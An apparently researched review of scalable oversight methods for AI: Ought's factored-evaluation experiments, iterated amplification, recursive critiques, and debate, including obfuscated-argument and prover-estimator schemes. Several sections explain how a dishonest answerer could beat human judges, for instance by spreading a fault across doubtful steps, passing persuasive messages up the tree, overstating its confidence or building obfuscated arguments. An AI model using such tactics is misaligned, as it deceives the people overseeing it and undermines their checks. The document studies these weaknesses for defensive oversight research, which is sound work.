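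Random mistakes may do less harm in training than the error bound suggests, because the bound assumes that one of the two answers in every comparison is wrong. Ought's experiments fit this assumption because they paired an honest expert with one who tried to deceive the judge. But a model in training usually writes both answers itself. As long as its judges are right more often than wrong, training makes the correct answer more common, and a judge can't pick the wrong answer when both are right. Random errors then no longer build up from one level to the next. If most judges make the same mistake, however, the model learns to give the wrong answer both times, and every judge who asks that subquestion receives it.

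### Dividing the task or dividing its evaluation

Until March 2019, Ought's participants divided up the task itself, an approach Ought calls factored generation. For example, a participant asked to list the nouns in a sentence might have given each half to someone else and combined the two lists. In factored evaluation, experts propose complete answers, and the participants divide up only the work of deciding which is better.

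Ought gives four reasons for the change. The first is that experts and models can already answer some questions well, so rebuilding those answers from small pieces would be wasteful. A developer can train a model to answer in whatever way works best, as long as judges can evaluate the result.

Checking an answer is also often easier than finding one. To check a completed Sudoku, 27 people could each take one row, column or box and confirm that it contains the numbers 1 to 9. None of them would need to know how to solve the puzzle. This advantage disappears for questions such as whether a painting is original.

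Ought also found that dividing any interesting task into subquestions produced enormous trees. It considered letting experts answer whole branches and having adversaries choose which branches to examine in full, with the adversaries winning if they found a case where the division failed. This setup is already close to factored evaluation, because one side proposes answers and the other tries to show they are wrong.

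The last reason is that factored evaluation provides a reward for training by comparing a model's attempts at a task. A demonstration shows one good way to do the task, but if the model can't copy it exactly, the demonstration doesn't show which of the model's imperfect attempts is better. Ought still expected working systems to combine both approaches.

### Iterated amplification

Factored evaluation is closely related to a training method called iterated amplification, in which a person gets help from the model they are training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(M) to mean a human answering a question with access to a model M. In the simplest version, developers repeatedly train M to imitate Amp(M).

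*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) describes how the model improves. At first the model's answers are random and don't help the human, who can answer only the easiest questions. The model learns to copy the human's answers. The human can then use the model's answers to work out slightly harder questions, which the model learns next. If this keeps working, the final model approximates an exponentially large team of people, although each round of training splits questions into subquestions only once.

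They tested the method on five artificial tasks. In one, a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items was repeated a given number of times, and the model had to work out where an item would end up. To find an item's position after ten shuffles, the helper asks where it is after five, then where an item starting from that position would be after five more. The model eventually learned to answer such questions directly.

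The method needed only 6,000 to 24,000 examples of how to divide questions, depending on the task, while ordinary training on correct answers needed tens of millions. However, it used about twice as much computation per question, and accuracy fell slightly with each additional level because each harder answer relied on several easier ones. A program divided the questions in place of a person, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide up real questions.

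In this version, the model learns by imitation. The researchers expected that many important applications would instead use the assisted human's judgments as a reward. A human comparing two answers would ask the model subquestions before choosing one, and the model would be trained to give answers that the human chooses. Ought describes factored evaluation as effectively the same method.

The judge's assistants are then copies of the model being trained. Christiano and colleagues argue that copies are easier to coordinate than a team of people because each is trained only to answer the question it receives, so nobody has to manage office politics or conflicting preferences. But the copies also share their mistakes, so a vote among them may be much less reliable than a vote among people with different knowledge. And if training rewards a copy for sub-answers that merely sound right, it has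 the same incentive problem as the top-level answerer.

### Judgments that don't divide into parts

Some judgments are hard to divide into subquestions because the evidence is spread across a whole text. Ought gives the example of a film review that conveys the critic's approval through a long description of scenes rather than in any single sentence. A judge who sees only a few short quotations may miss that approval, even if they are accurate.

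Dividing a question can also make the answer worse. Of the methods compared in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (2023), having a model reason through the whole question at once gave the most accurate answers. Having it answer separate subquestions was less accurate, but its stated reasoning reflected more faithfully how it had reached its answer. When the researchers biased the context, accuracy fell by 3.6 points with separate subquestions and by at least 10.5 points with each of the other methods. The models were much weaker than today's, so the amount of accuracy lost by dividing questions may have changed, but the results show that a judge might have to accept less accurate answers to get reasoning that is easier to check.

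Christiano and colleagues reply that the division into subquestions doesn't have to be efficient or complete. Their example is a choice between two designs for a public transport system, whose real results would take ten years to arrive. The judge could ask separately about usefulness, cost and risks, and divide usefulness further into routes, reliability and expected passenger numbers. If ten copies of a model working together do only 10% better than one copy, the model can still learn from them. The judge still has to decide how much reliability is worth in money, and the researchers hope the model will learn such values from the judge's decisions.

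Bowkis and colleagues agree that dividing a question helps if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but they think it is an open question how often this is true for difficult research. They also point out that correct sub-answers can lead to a wrong conclusion if the sub-answers are uncertain for the same reason.

Suppose a bridge passes four safety tests, each of which misses a dangerous fault 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all four would miss the fault is 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000. If they all rely on the same sensor, that chance could be as high as 1 in 10. Even if four judges each correctly report that their test misses 10% of faults, the judge who combines their reports could overestimate the strength of the evidence a thousandfold by assuming the tests are independent.

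The judge could ask whether the tests share a method, but some connections are harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can depend on one another even when no two of them do, so checking each pair isn't enough. They conclude that current methods don't handle this problem satisfactorily, because those methods assume that combining the sub-answers is straightforward.

### The cost of asking so many questions

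Large trees are slow. One of Ought's human trees ran for more than two months without reaching a verdict at the top, after 42 subquestions and 195 assignments. Checking a claim about all 200 pages of the bridge report, one page at a time, would take five levels of subquestions if each question were split into three, and the full tree would have 364 judges.

Some answers need far less checking than others. An answerer can show that two supports are undecided just by quoting page 140, but someone would have to check every page to show that nothing in the report raises a doubt about the bridge. Ought also tried having the two experts agree to follow a single branch, which keeps the tree small but relies on them to choose the right branch.

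Iterated amplification reduces the amount of judging in a different way. Once a model has learned to answer the subquestions directly, only the top-level question needs a judge. Christiano and colleagues also trained a second model to imitate the helper's choice of subquestions, so they didn't have to consult the helper every time. The method works only if the training questions include the kinds of subquestions that judges will ask. A model trained only on questions about whether to have eye surgery might be unreliable at summarising a clinical trial.

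### An adversary who looks for the weakest step

The error bound assumes that a judge's mistakes happen by chance, but a dishonest answerer can make them more likely. Suppose judges get 1% of ordinary subquestions wrong and 60% of those that depend on recognising irony. An answerer rewarded for winning would learn to base its case on ironic quotations, so the average error rate would be a poor guide to its chance of winning.

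In the film-review experiment, Ought accepted a claim only if judges considered every step in its argument likely to be valid. This strict rule gives some protection against false claims because an honest critic has to expose only one faulty step. If judges catch that step 70% of the time, the false claim passes at most 30% of the time.

This protection also leads to some true claims being rejected. If judges accept each of a true claim's five sound steps 95% of the time, the claim passes only 77% of the time. Ought preferred this because it considered accepting false claims the worse error. But a dishonest answerer can spread a fault across several slightly doubtful steps. If judges accept each of five such steps 90% of the time, the false claim passes 59% of the time.

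Winning sub-answers can also carry persuasive messages up the tree. A sub-answer might end with an alarming warning for whoever asked the original question, and well-meaning judges might pass it on because it sounds urgent. Keeping answers short leaves less room for such messages, but also less for honest explanations.

A dishonest answerer could also break an easy question into claims so hard that an honest rival can't find the flaw. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) identifies this weakness in many recursive methods. Factored evaluation gives judges some protection because they choose the subquestions, but a judge who doesn't know what to ask and lets the answerers propose the procedure loses much of it.

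## Tests of recursive evaluation with human judges

In 2019 Ought tested factored evaluation with people in every role. In a typical round, a judge had to decide what a reviewer for the music site Pitchfork thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, so they never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick the judge into accepting a plausible wrong answer.

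The experts could say anything, but neither could misquote the review or misstate where a quotation came from. The rest followed the usual procedure, with up to six questions per judge and a new judge for each question.

After several months, Ought reported that it had not yet shown that the method works reliably on these texts. Showing this would require judges to choose the honest answer consistently, even against a very strong malicious expert. The report gives no success rate.

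Some rounds never produced a result, including the two-month tree, which involved 22 people, 42 subquestions and 195 assignments. To fix this, Ought used a single-branch rule called Most Interesting Branch, in which the experts agree on one path through the tree and accept each other's answers everywhere else. If every judge asks six questions, a full tree with three levels of subquestions needs 259 judges, while a single path needs four. The rule lets rounds finish, but a malicious expert has no reason to agree to the path that would expose the lie.

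Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as participants tried to win. Some participants split each answer into separate claims and asked for evidence for each one. Others asked the experts how likely each answer was to be better and which parts were likely to mislead. Another idea was to have the experts write a complete argument in a fixed format before judging began. Ought found that many of these tactics suited only album reviews and the rules of the game. It concluded that a few people, preferably with some knowledge of probability and logic, would have to work on strategies full-time. A company that used factored evaluation would therefore probably have to give its judges a procedure instead of expecting them to invent one.

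### One step of an argument at a time

Ought's next study, *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (January 2020), used arguments written in advance. An expert read a Roger Ebert film review and wrote a claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. The expert had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true or at least 90% sure that it was false. The expert then built the best case for the claim, called a claim tree, even if the claim was false. Another expert who had read the review added quotations meant to undermine each step.

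Ought prepared each tree at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw quotations for and against it. At depth 2, the expert supported the claim with subclaims and supported each subclaim with quotations. A judge saw one step at a time and estimated how likely it was to hold. For example, a judge might see the subclaims and estimate how likely the main claim was to be true if they all were.

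Ought collected 2,722 judgments. Depth-2 trees had 4.2 steps on average. Choosing questions had been one of the hardest parts of the 2019 game. Judges in this study didn't choose any, so it tests only whether people can judge short steps that someone else has prepared.

### Accuracy at each depth

Judges who saw only the claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median estimate was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they judged 20 of 51 claims correctly. They evidently could infer little from the wording of the claims, so any improvement at greater depths had to come from the evidence.

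To turn the estimates into a verdict, Ought chose a percentile and a threshold. For example, a step might pass if the 25th percentile of its judges' estimates is above 50%. A claim passes if all its steps do. Ought cared most about precision, the share of accepted claims that are true. For each depth, it looked for the settings that gave the highest recall (the share of true claims accepted) while keeping precision above 80%.

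| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentile, threshold | 72nd, 59% | 30th, 69% | 1st, 23% |
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Recall | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |

These counts add up to 51 trees at depths 0 and 1 and 49 at depth 2, although Ought says elsewhere that it analysed 49 trees at every depth.

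Ought chose the settings after seeing the data, which can inflate the results. In the depth-0 column, where judges were guessing, the best settings still gave an accuracy of 0.55 and perfect precision, the latter based on only two accepted claims. Rejecting every claim would have given an accuracy of 0.51. Choosing the settings this way probably raised the accuracy at depths 1 and 2 as well. Even without that problem, with 34 correct verdicts out of 49, the margin of error is about 13 percentage points either way. The difference between depths 1 and 2 amounts to about two trees, and Ought says its results don't show whether it is significant.

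Other settings gave very different results at depth 2.

| Percentile, threshold | Precision | Recall | Accuracy | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st, 23% | 0.91 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 4% |
| 1st, 29% | 0.90 | 0.38 | 0.67 | 4% |
| 25th, 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 32% |
| 50th, 75% | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 16% |

The last column, calculated from the others, shows how the settings would affect a reward. If an expert earned $1 for every accepted claim, a true claim would earn 42 cents on average in the top row and a false one 4 cents. In the bottom row, a true claim would earn 25 cents and a false one 16. True claims would earn more in both rows, but these experts were not competing for such a reward, and an answerer trained on it would learn to write false claims that are accepted more often.

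High precision depended on a single judge usually being able to veto a claim. A depth-2 tree received about 32 estimates on average, and the 1st percentile is close to the lowest estimate, so one estimate well below 23% was usually enough to reject a claim. Each extra judge made a veto more likely, and Ought did not use the same number of judges for every step.

The results were this sensitive because judges disagreed widely about the same step. Judges also tended to believe what they read. Their average estimate was above 50% for most steps, even for claims the experts had written to be false.

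### The weakest-step rule

A claim passes only if all its steps pass, so its weakest step determines whether it passes. Ought's data provide some support for this rule. At the 25th percentile, nine of the 25 trees for false claims had a step below 25%, compared with one of the 24 trees for true claims. A very weak step was therefore a good sign that a claim was false, but 16 false claims had no such step.

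*Position* (2026), a paper on evaluating AI systems, recommends using the weakest link's score by default when safety is at stake and each part depends on the others. It objects to evaluators averaging scores without saying that this is a choice. If judges rate three steps at 90% and one at 10%, the average is 70%, which hides a step that probably fails.

Still, the rule can be too lenient. Four steps rated at 60% all pass a threshold of 50%, but if the claim needs all four and they are independent, the chance that they all hold is 13%. The rule can also be too strict. If a review supports a claim in four separate places, one badly chosen quotation makes the claim fail. An answerer rewarded under this rule would learn to leave out true supporting points that a judge might doubt, because every extra step is another chance to fail.

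Systems that use language models to check facts often work similarly, accepting a claim only if every subclaim is true. *Reasoning-CV* (2025) points out that splitting a claim incorrectly can make the final verdict wrong even when the verdict on every subclaim is right.

### The high-school activists

Ought reviewed the mistakes its judges made at the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that judges had accepted, one more than its precision figure implies. Judges also rejected 12 true claims.

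One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The expert defending it cited two real quotations from the review, which called the activists "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". The reviewer was describing immature people in their twenties, one of them a college graduate. But the clues to their age were scattered through the review, and the opposing expert could not fit them into a 200-character rebuttal. Requiring experts to quote accurately doesn't prevent such claims, because the quotations supporting them are accurate. Ought describes these claims as more than 60% likely given the quotation alone and less than 10% likely given the whole review.

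Another claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the reviewer emphasised the film's politics and was excited that the film was spreading. However, the reviewer was excited by the film's artistic treatment of history. Judges did not notice that the conclusion didn't follow from the subclaims, and the opposing expert could not point this out because no passage in the review described the error. Ought suggested letting opposing experts argue in their own words and making each step simpler, but it had tested neither.

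In eight of the 12 cases where judges rejected a true claim, mistakes by the expert who built the tree contributed substantially. These errors look easier to fix than the others, because a second expert could have reviewed the trees before the judges saw them.

The claims may also have suited the method, because Ought's employees wrote them knowing the purpose of the study and chose claims that a depth-2 tree could support well. Evans (2020) announced the results on the forum LessWrong in *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*. Wei Dai later commented that the results did not seem very conclusive. He also asked why he could find no further experiments and what that meant for the approach, but nobody replied.

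### Critiques of critiques

Factored evaluation breaks a judgment into smaller ones. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested a procedure in which people judge earlier judgments. Two people answer a question, and a third compares their answers, explains which is right and gives a final answer. Another person then compares two such critiques, and so on. The researchers expected each level to be easier than the one below, because earlier critics would already have found the important points.

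The researchers gave 32 graduates five tests of 64 multiple-choice questions each, with up to 20 minutes per question at every level. A critique of critiques relies on two answers and two critiques, so it takes about as much work as five separate answers. To check whether any gain came from this structure or only from the extra work, the researchers compared it with majority votes among answers or critiques that took about the same effort. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, with the better of the two votes in the last column.

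| Test | Answers | Critiques | Critiques of critiques | Best equal-effort vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 49.1 | 58.1 | 60.9 | 60.8 |
| Mathematics | 66.3 | 82.5 | 90.6 | 86.6 |
| Chinese | 71.6 | 78.7 | 84.4 | 84.4 |
| Visual puzzles | 65.0 | 75.0 | 79.7 | 78.1 |
| Civil service examination | 69.7 | 84.4 | 85.9 | 84.9 |

Critiques of critiques were much more accurate than single answers, but on average they beat the best vote by only 1.4 percentage points, which is less than one question in 64. Most of the improvement over single answers could therefore have come from the extra work. The critics did more than count earlier verdicts, since they were 3 to 9 points more accurate than a simple majority of those verdicts.

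The researchers added a third level of critique on two of the tests. Accuracy rose to 67.2% in English and 93.8% in mathematics, about two or three more correct answers than the best vote. People also became more confident at higher levels, and on four of the five tests they spent less time judging a critique of critiques than an answer. Higher levels therefore seemed somewhat easier to judge when the arguments were written by people.

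These judges had an advantage over Ought's because they could read the question and any source text in full, and nobody was trying to deceive them. The experiment shows how people can pool their skill on a difficult question, but it provides little evidence about judges who can't read all of the source text.

### When a model writes the critiques

Wen and colleagues then had the 7-billion and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5 write the answers and critiques. The questions covered mathematics and English, and the models did better on them than the human judges. The table shows the percentage of questions people got right when they answered alone and when they judged the model's work at each level.

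| Test and model | Alone | Judging answers | Judging critiques | Judging critiques of critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 7 billion | 43.8 | 53.1 | 56.3 | 54.7 |
| Mathematics, 72 billion | 43.8 | 68.8 | 70.3 | 65.6 |
| English, 7 billion | 34.4 | 59.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 |
| English, 72 billion | 34.4 | 67.2 | 64.1 | 71.9 |

People were far more accurate when judging the model's work than when answering alone, but they could have achieved much of that gain by copying the model. On the harder test of being more accurate than the work they were judging, they succeeded in 10 of the 12 cases, by 1.6 to 8.6 points. The researchers did not report equal-effort votes for this experiment.

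Accuracy was lower at the highest level than at the level below it in three of the four rows. The drops were only one to three questions, but they do not support the idea that each further level of a model's critiques is easier to judge.

The researchers also had models do all the judging. On most questions, critiques at every level did little to improve on the first answers. When both answers were wrong, Qwen2.5 with 14 billion parameters found the right answer in 1.1% of cases, and Gemma 2, a 9-billion-parameter Google model, in 13.6%. When only one answer was wrong, they were right 55.5% and 42.3% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed. Both models are small and old by 2026 standards, and stronger ones may make better critics. But even a stronger critic that can't open the bridge report depends on someone at a lower level having mentioned page 140.

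### Simpler steps and steadier verdicts

Later experiments have tested parts of the 2020 method with language models, usually to check facts rather than set rewards. They support Ought's suggestion that judges would do better with simpler steps. *CREDENCE* (2026) gives two versions of a claim about a gene that differ only in whether the gene causes or delays the loss of certain nerve cells. When a model judged each version as a whole, it accepted both, because the rest of the claim was true. When the claim was split into three parts, the model rejected the false part.

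Models have also become better at dividing questions. In 2019 a system that Ought built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, split compound questions, searched for the answers and got about 30% right. In *FineVerify* (2026), newer models split a question into separate requirements and check a proposed answer against each one. Its researchers reviewed a sample of the splits and found them generally faithful to the original questions. They also reviewed 266 verdicts on single requirements and agreed with 256 (96%).

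That is much more consistent than the estimates of Ought's judges, but the tasks were different. A reviewer could compare each requirement with the evidence the model had found, while Ought's judges had to work out what a critic meant from a few lines. The reviewers also saw a model's verdicts, which may have made agreement more likely. Some small questions still require judgment, such as Bowkis and colleagues' example of how relevant one experiment is to whether an AI system is secretly working against its developers. If the judge gets that wrong, a safety assessment that relies on the experiment can fail too.

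Model judges also raise false alarms. *Counsel* (2026) had people check the errors that model judges claimed to find in other models' work. Critiques from one judge, GPT-OSS-120B, were 60% precise on one set of tasks and 58% precise on another. Under the weakest-step rule, a single false alarm is enough to reject a good answer.

### Noticing what is missing

When Ought's judges accepted false claims, it was most often because they overlooked missing evidence. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) shows why splitting an answer into separate claims may not prevent this. A judge can confirm every claim without noticing what the answer leaves out.

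Zhang gave model judges a question, a complete reference answer and a proposed answer. Some proposed answers contained only half of what they should. On one set of 200 questions, GPT-4.1 recognised 16% of the incomplete answers when it split the proposed answer into parts, about 47% when it judged the proposed answer as a whole, and 87% when it split the reference into parts and looked for each one in the proposed answer. On questions where the wrong answers were common misconceptions, splitting the proposed answer worked at least as well as judging it whole.

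The size of the effect depends on how Zhang made the incomplete answers. Zhang cut references in half, which produces exactly the fault that a judge finds by checking an answer against the reference point by point. When Zhang labelled 60 cases by hand, using a looser standard of completeness, splitting the proposed answer did slightly better than judging it whole.

A more basic limit for Ought's problem is that the method requires a complete reference. A judge who had one for the bridge question would already know about the two undecided supports. Ought's judges saw only the steps that an expert had chosen to present, so they were in the same position as the judge who splits up the proposed answer. The opposing expert had read the whole review and could have listed what was missing, but the rules allowed only quotations.

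### When splitting makes judgments worse

Splitting a claim into subclaims doesn't reliably help, even without an opponent. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (2025) notes that the effect varies with the length of the text and the strength of the model checking it. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) tested splitting on real-world claims, using evidence and truth labels that people had added for each subclaim. Splitting helped when each subclaim came with its own evidence and the verdicts on subclaims were reliable. It could make no difference or do harm when the verdicts were noisy or the evidence only loosely matched the subclaims.

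How the parts are combined also matters, as it did in 2020. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared having models give an overall judgment with having them score separate criteria. On one task, scoring the criteria separately reduced GPT-4o's agreement with people from 0.54 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes such results partly to how the separate scores were added up, and finds no consistent advantage for either approach.

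Judges might do better if they saw more of the argument. In *Scaling Evaluation-time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), a model judges one step at a time but also sees all the earlier steps. That could help a judge notice a leap like the one in the claim about China. But a judge near the end has to read almost the whole argument, which Ought's limits were meant to avoid.

### People checking a model's claims

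Few of these later tests involved human judges who knew less than the answerer. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two that did. In one, 192 people answered difficult two-option questions after talking to GPT-4, which they knew was usually but not always right. It was right on 75% of the questions. Half of the participants first read its arguments for both options. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but gave no overall advantage. For example, if an aid raised accuracy by nine percentage points on the quarter of questions the model got wrong and lowered it by three points on the rest, overall accuracy would not change.

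The other study is closer to factored evaluation. People read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, and half also received structured guidance from the model on how to check its claims. The guidance did not help overall. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even when the answers were wrong. So rising confidence is weak evidence that a judgment has become easier, including in the experiments with critiques of critiques.

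Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people working with a model had done better than either alone. They found that much of this success probably came from the people knowing things the model didn't. That advantage shrinks as models improve, and Ought's judges lacked it because everything they knew about a review came from the experts.

None of these experiments trained an answerer on the verdicts, so they don't show whether recursive evaluation would make answers more honest. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery, 2025) proposes a measure that comes closer to this question by comparing the scores a procedure gives to truthful and deceptive answerers. Researchers can use it to test different procedures in the same way. The paper demonstrates the measure on debate, but not on factored evaluation.

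## Paying a rival answerer to expose errors

Ought's judges accepted false claims mostly because nobody had shown them the missing evidence. Debate gives a rival answerer a reason to show it. Two answerers argue before a judge, the judge picks a winner, and the developer rewards only the winner. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed this method for training models whose work people can't check directly.

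Both answerers see the question and state their answers, then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the exchange and picks the answerer that gave the most true and useful information. The payoffs sum to zero, as in the comparison game, so an answerer can gain as much by exposing its rival's error as by improving its own case.

On the bridge question, one answerer claims that the inspectors found every support sound, and its rival quotes the passage on page 140. The judge can then settle the question by reading one paragraph. The judge must be able to trust the quotation, so the developer would need a program that checks quotations against the report. Irving and colleagues point out that arguing about a coin flip is useless if nobody reveals the coin.

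Each answerer chooses its own answer, and both may choose the same one, so the rule doesn't force either to lie. The researchers hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, in which case training should push both answerers towards the truth. After training, the developer can skip the argument and give users only the opening answer.

### One path instead of the whole tree

Irving and colleagues use the example of choosing a holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate covers only the objections that might change the result, while a full comparison would also cover beaches, temperatures and every other destination. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because she has stopped defending Alaska against Bali.

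The full case for choosing a destination is a tree of all the arguments and replies. A debate follows one path through it, and if both sides choose their best replies, the result of that path is evidence about the rest. Similarly, when a novice watches two strong players finish a game of Go, the result is evidence about the lines they didn't play.

A rival can save the judge much work. Suppose Alice claims that there are 82,026 prime numbers below 1,048,576, when there are 82,025. Bob asks her to count the primes in each half of the range. Her two counts must add up to her total, so at least one is wrong. Bob picks a half with a wrong count, and they repeat the process on that half. After 20 halvings a single number remains, and the judge tests whether it is prime. The judge has then checked 20 sums and tested one number, instead of testing more than a million. For the 200-page report, a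 single path of subquestions would need six judges, while the full tree needed 364.

In the researchers' one experiment, the judge was an image classifier that had to identify a handwritten digit from a few pixels. With six random pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest program and a lying one took turns choosing the six pixels, and the liar had to name its digit at the start, the honest program won 88.9% of the time. It won only 74.4% of the time when the liar could change its claim during the game.

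An answerer loses a debate if a rival exposes a single flaw, even if the answerer's other points are good. This rule suits proofs better than conclusions that rest on many weak pieces of evidence. For such conclusions, Irving and colleagues suggest that answerers state their confidence in each point, so that a rival can attack a weak point only if the answerer overstated it.

### What a limited judge can decide

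The theory replaces the human judge with an algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. On its own, H can settle only questions that are easy to compute. If a model proposes an answer x and H checks it, the two can settle the class of problems called NP, which includes finding the solution to a large Sudoku. Adding a rival that replies with y extends this to questions of the form

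there is an x such that, for every y, H(q, x, y) = 1.

Alice wins if she can find an x that no reply can refute. Each extra turn adds another "there is" or "for every" to the chain. If the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. The proof uses the standard result that any such problem can be written as a chain of this kind. One such problem is finding perfect play in a version of Go with a limited number of turns.

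The theorem assumes both answerers play perfectly, which may take unlimited computing power. It also assumes the judge applies H without mistakes. Human judges may reject a sound argument because they already believe the opposite. Irving and colleagues consider it an open question whether people judge well enough for debate to work. They call the theorem an analogy and don't expect trained models to solve every problem in PSPACE.

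### A flaw that neither side can find

Bob could catch Alice's false count of primes only because he knew the right count for each half. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported what happens when the honest side knows that an argument is wrong but doesn't know where.

They ran debates between people about physics problems. Their first judges, hired through the site Positly, were often inattentive or reasoned poorly. The researchers then accepted only people who answered all five critical-reasoning questions correctly and got at least one easy physics problem wrong, so that judges would be careful but unable to solve the problems themselves.

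Barnes and Christiano found ways to stop several dishonest tactics. Liars used ambiguous words and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the rules let a rival question an earlier saved copy of the answerer that hadn't seen the rest of the debate. Rewarding only the winner also encouraged false confidence, because if a statement is 98% likely to be true, a liar who gives it 99.99% looks better than an honest answerer 98% of the time. A proper scoring rule removes the incentive to exaggerate.

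They had no remedy for what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two primes. A quick test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them. Suppose a liar claims that it has none, divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 1,000 ranges, and claims that each range contains no factor. Exactly one of these claims is false, and neither side knows which. An honest rival that challenges one claim has a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the false one. Otherwise, the rest of the debate concerns a true claim, and the liar wins. The rival would have to challenge 950 claims to have a 95% chance of exposing the lie.

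A liar can build such arguments for other subjects too. To defend a false claim F, it picks a statement A that is about 50% likely to be true, then claims "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false. The liar defends each of them in the same way with a new statement, which gives four claims, one of them false. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of them is false, and the liar doesn't need to know which.

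Barnes and Christiano doubt that the RSA example would fool anyone, because an honest answerer could explain that factoring is known to be hard. But they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. A judge can't simply distrust long arguments, since honest ones can be long too. In two honest arguments that they partly wrote out, the judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure of a single step to favour the honest side. A liar can also claim that an honest argument contains an error that it can't locate, and an honest rival has to say the same about an obfuscated argument.

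A reader suggested debating whether the argument itself was suspicious. Barnes and Christiano worry that an expert's reason may be hard to pass on. For example, someone who has solved many physics problems may feel that an approach will get messy but be unable to prove it to a layperson. They conclude that judges can trust an argument only if random checks would probably find a flaw if the argument were wrong, either because it is short or because it would take many flaws to make it wrong.

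### Writing out the whole argument

One reply is to make the answerer write out every step before the debate begins. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) gives rules under which the honest side can win with limited computation. An efficient algorithm acts as verifier and needs only a few human judgments. The first answerer's expected payoff is the probability that the verifier accepts its claim, and the second answerer's is one minus that probability. The first answerer can earn more than the second if the claim is true, and the second can earn more if it is false. "Doubly efficient" means that both the verifier and the honest answerer can do their part in reasonable time.

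The drawback is that the argument can be very long. A model trained this way to write code would have to document how and why each piece works, in enough detail to answer every plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument a person can judge may be far too long for a model to write, even when the model's own computation is short. For instance, if the argument needed the square of the model's number of steps, a computation of a million steps would require an argument of a trillion steps.

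The proof also leaves out human error. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that in this kind of analysis, the person's judgments define what is correct. If 73% of judges would accept a false step, the verifier cannot tell that it is false.

### Paying for errors in a rival's probabilities

In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, the debate still follows a single path through the argument, but the rival no longer has to find the flaw. One answerer, the prover, answers the question and splits its argument into a few subclaims. The rival, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then picks one subclaim and says whether its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat this with that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

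In each round the prover earns

weight × direction × (result − probability),

and the estimator loses the same amount. The direction is +1 for "too low", −1 for "too high" and 0 for "about right". The result is 1 if the claim comes out true and 0 if it comes out false. In the last round, the human judge supplies the result. In earlier rounds, the procedure draws answers to the next set of subclaims from the estimator's own probabilities and works out what they imply, so the prover earns money by finding inconsistencies.

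Suppose an argument has four subclaims, one of them is false, and nobody knows which. The estimator gives each a 75% chance of being true. A prover that picks one at random and declares 75% too low gains 0.25 three times in four and loses 0.75 otherwise, so it averages zero. Declaring 75% too high also averages zero. Only a prover that knew which subclaim was false could profit, earning 0.75 by declaring that subclaim's estimate too high. The estimator can therefore doubt the conclusion without locating the flaw. The prover's first payment depends on how likely the estimator considers its answer, so a false answer rated near zero earns almost nothing from that payment.

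To protect an honest prover from an estimator that doubts everything, the weight grows each round so that the final payment can outweigh earlier losses. The honest prover also needs an argument that small doubts about its subclaims don't undermine. The paper calls an argument ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, the conclusion has a probability of at most ρ × ε of changing.

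Suppose 200 of 300 studies find that a drug works. Overturning that majority would take serious flaws in 50 of the 200, or a quarter of them, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of 300 steps to be right, ρ is 300, because one error anywhere is enough to overturn it. An honest prover who made the second kind of argument would lose even if every step were true. The researchers accept this because the procedure can't distinguish such an argument from an obfuscated one.

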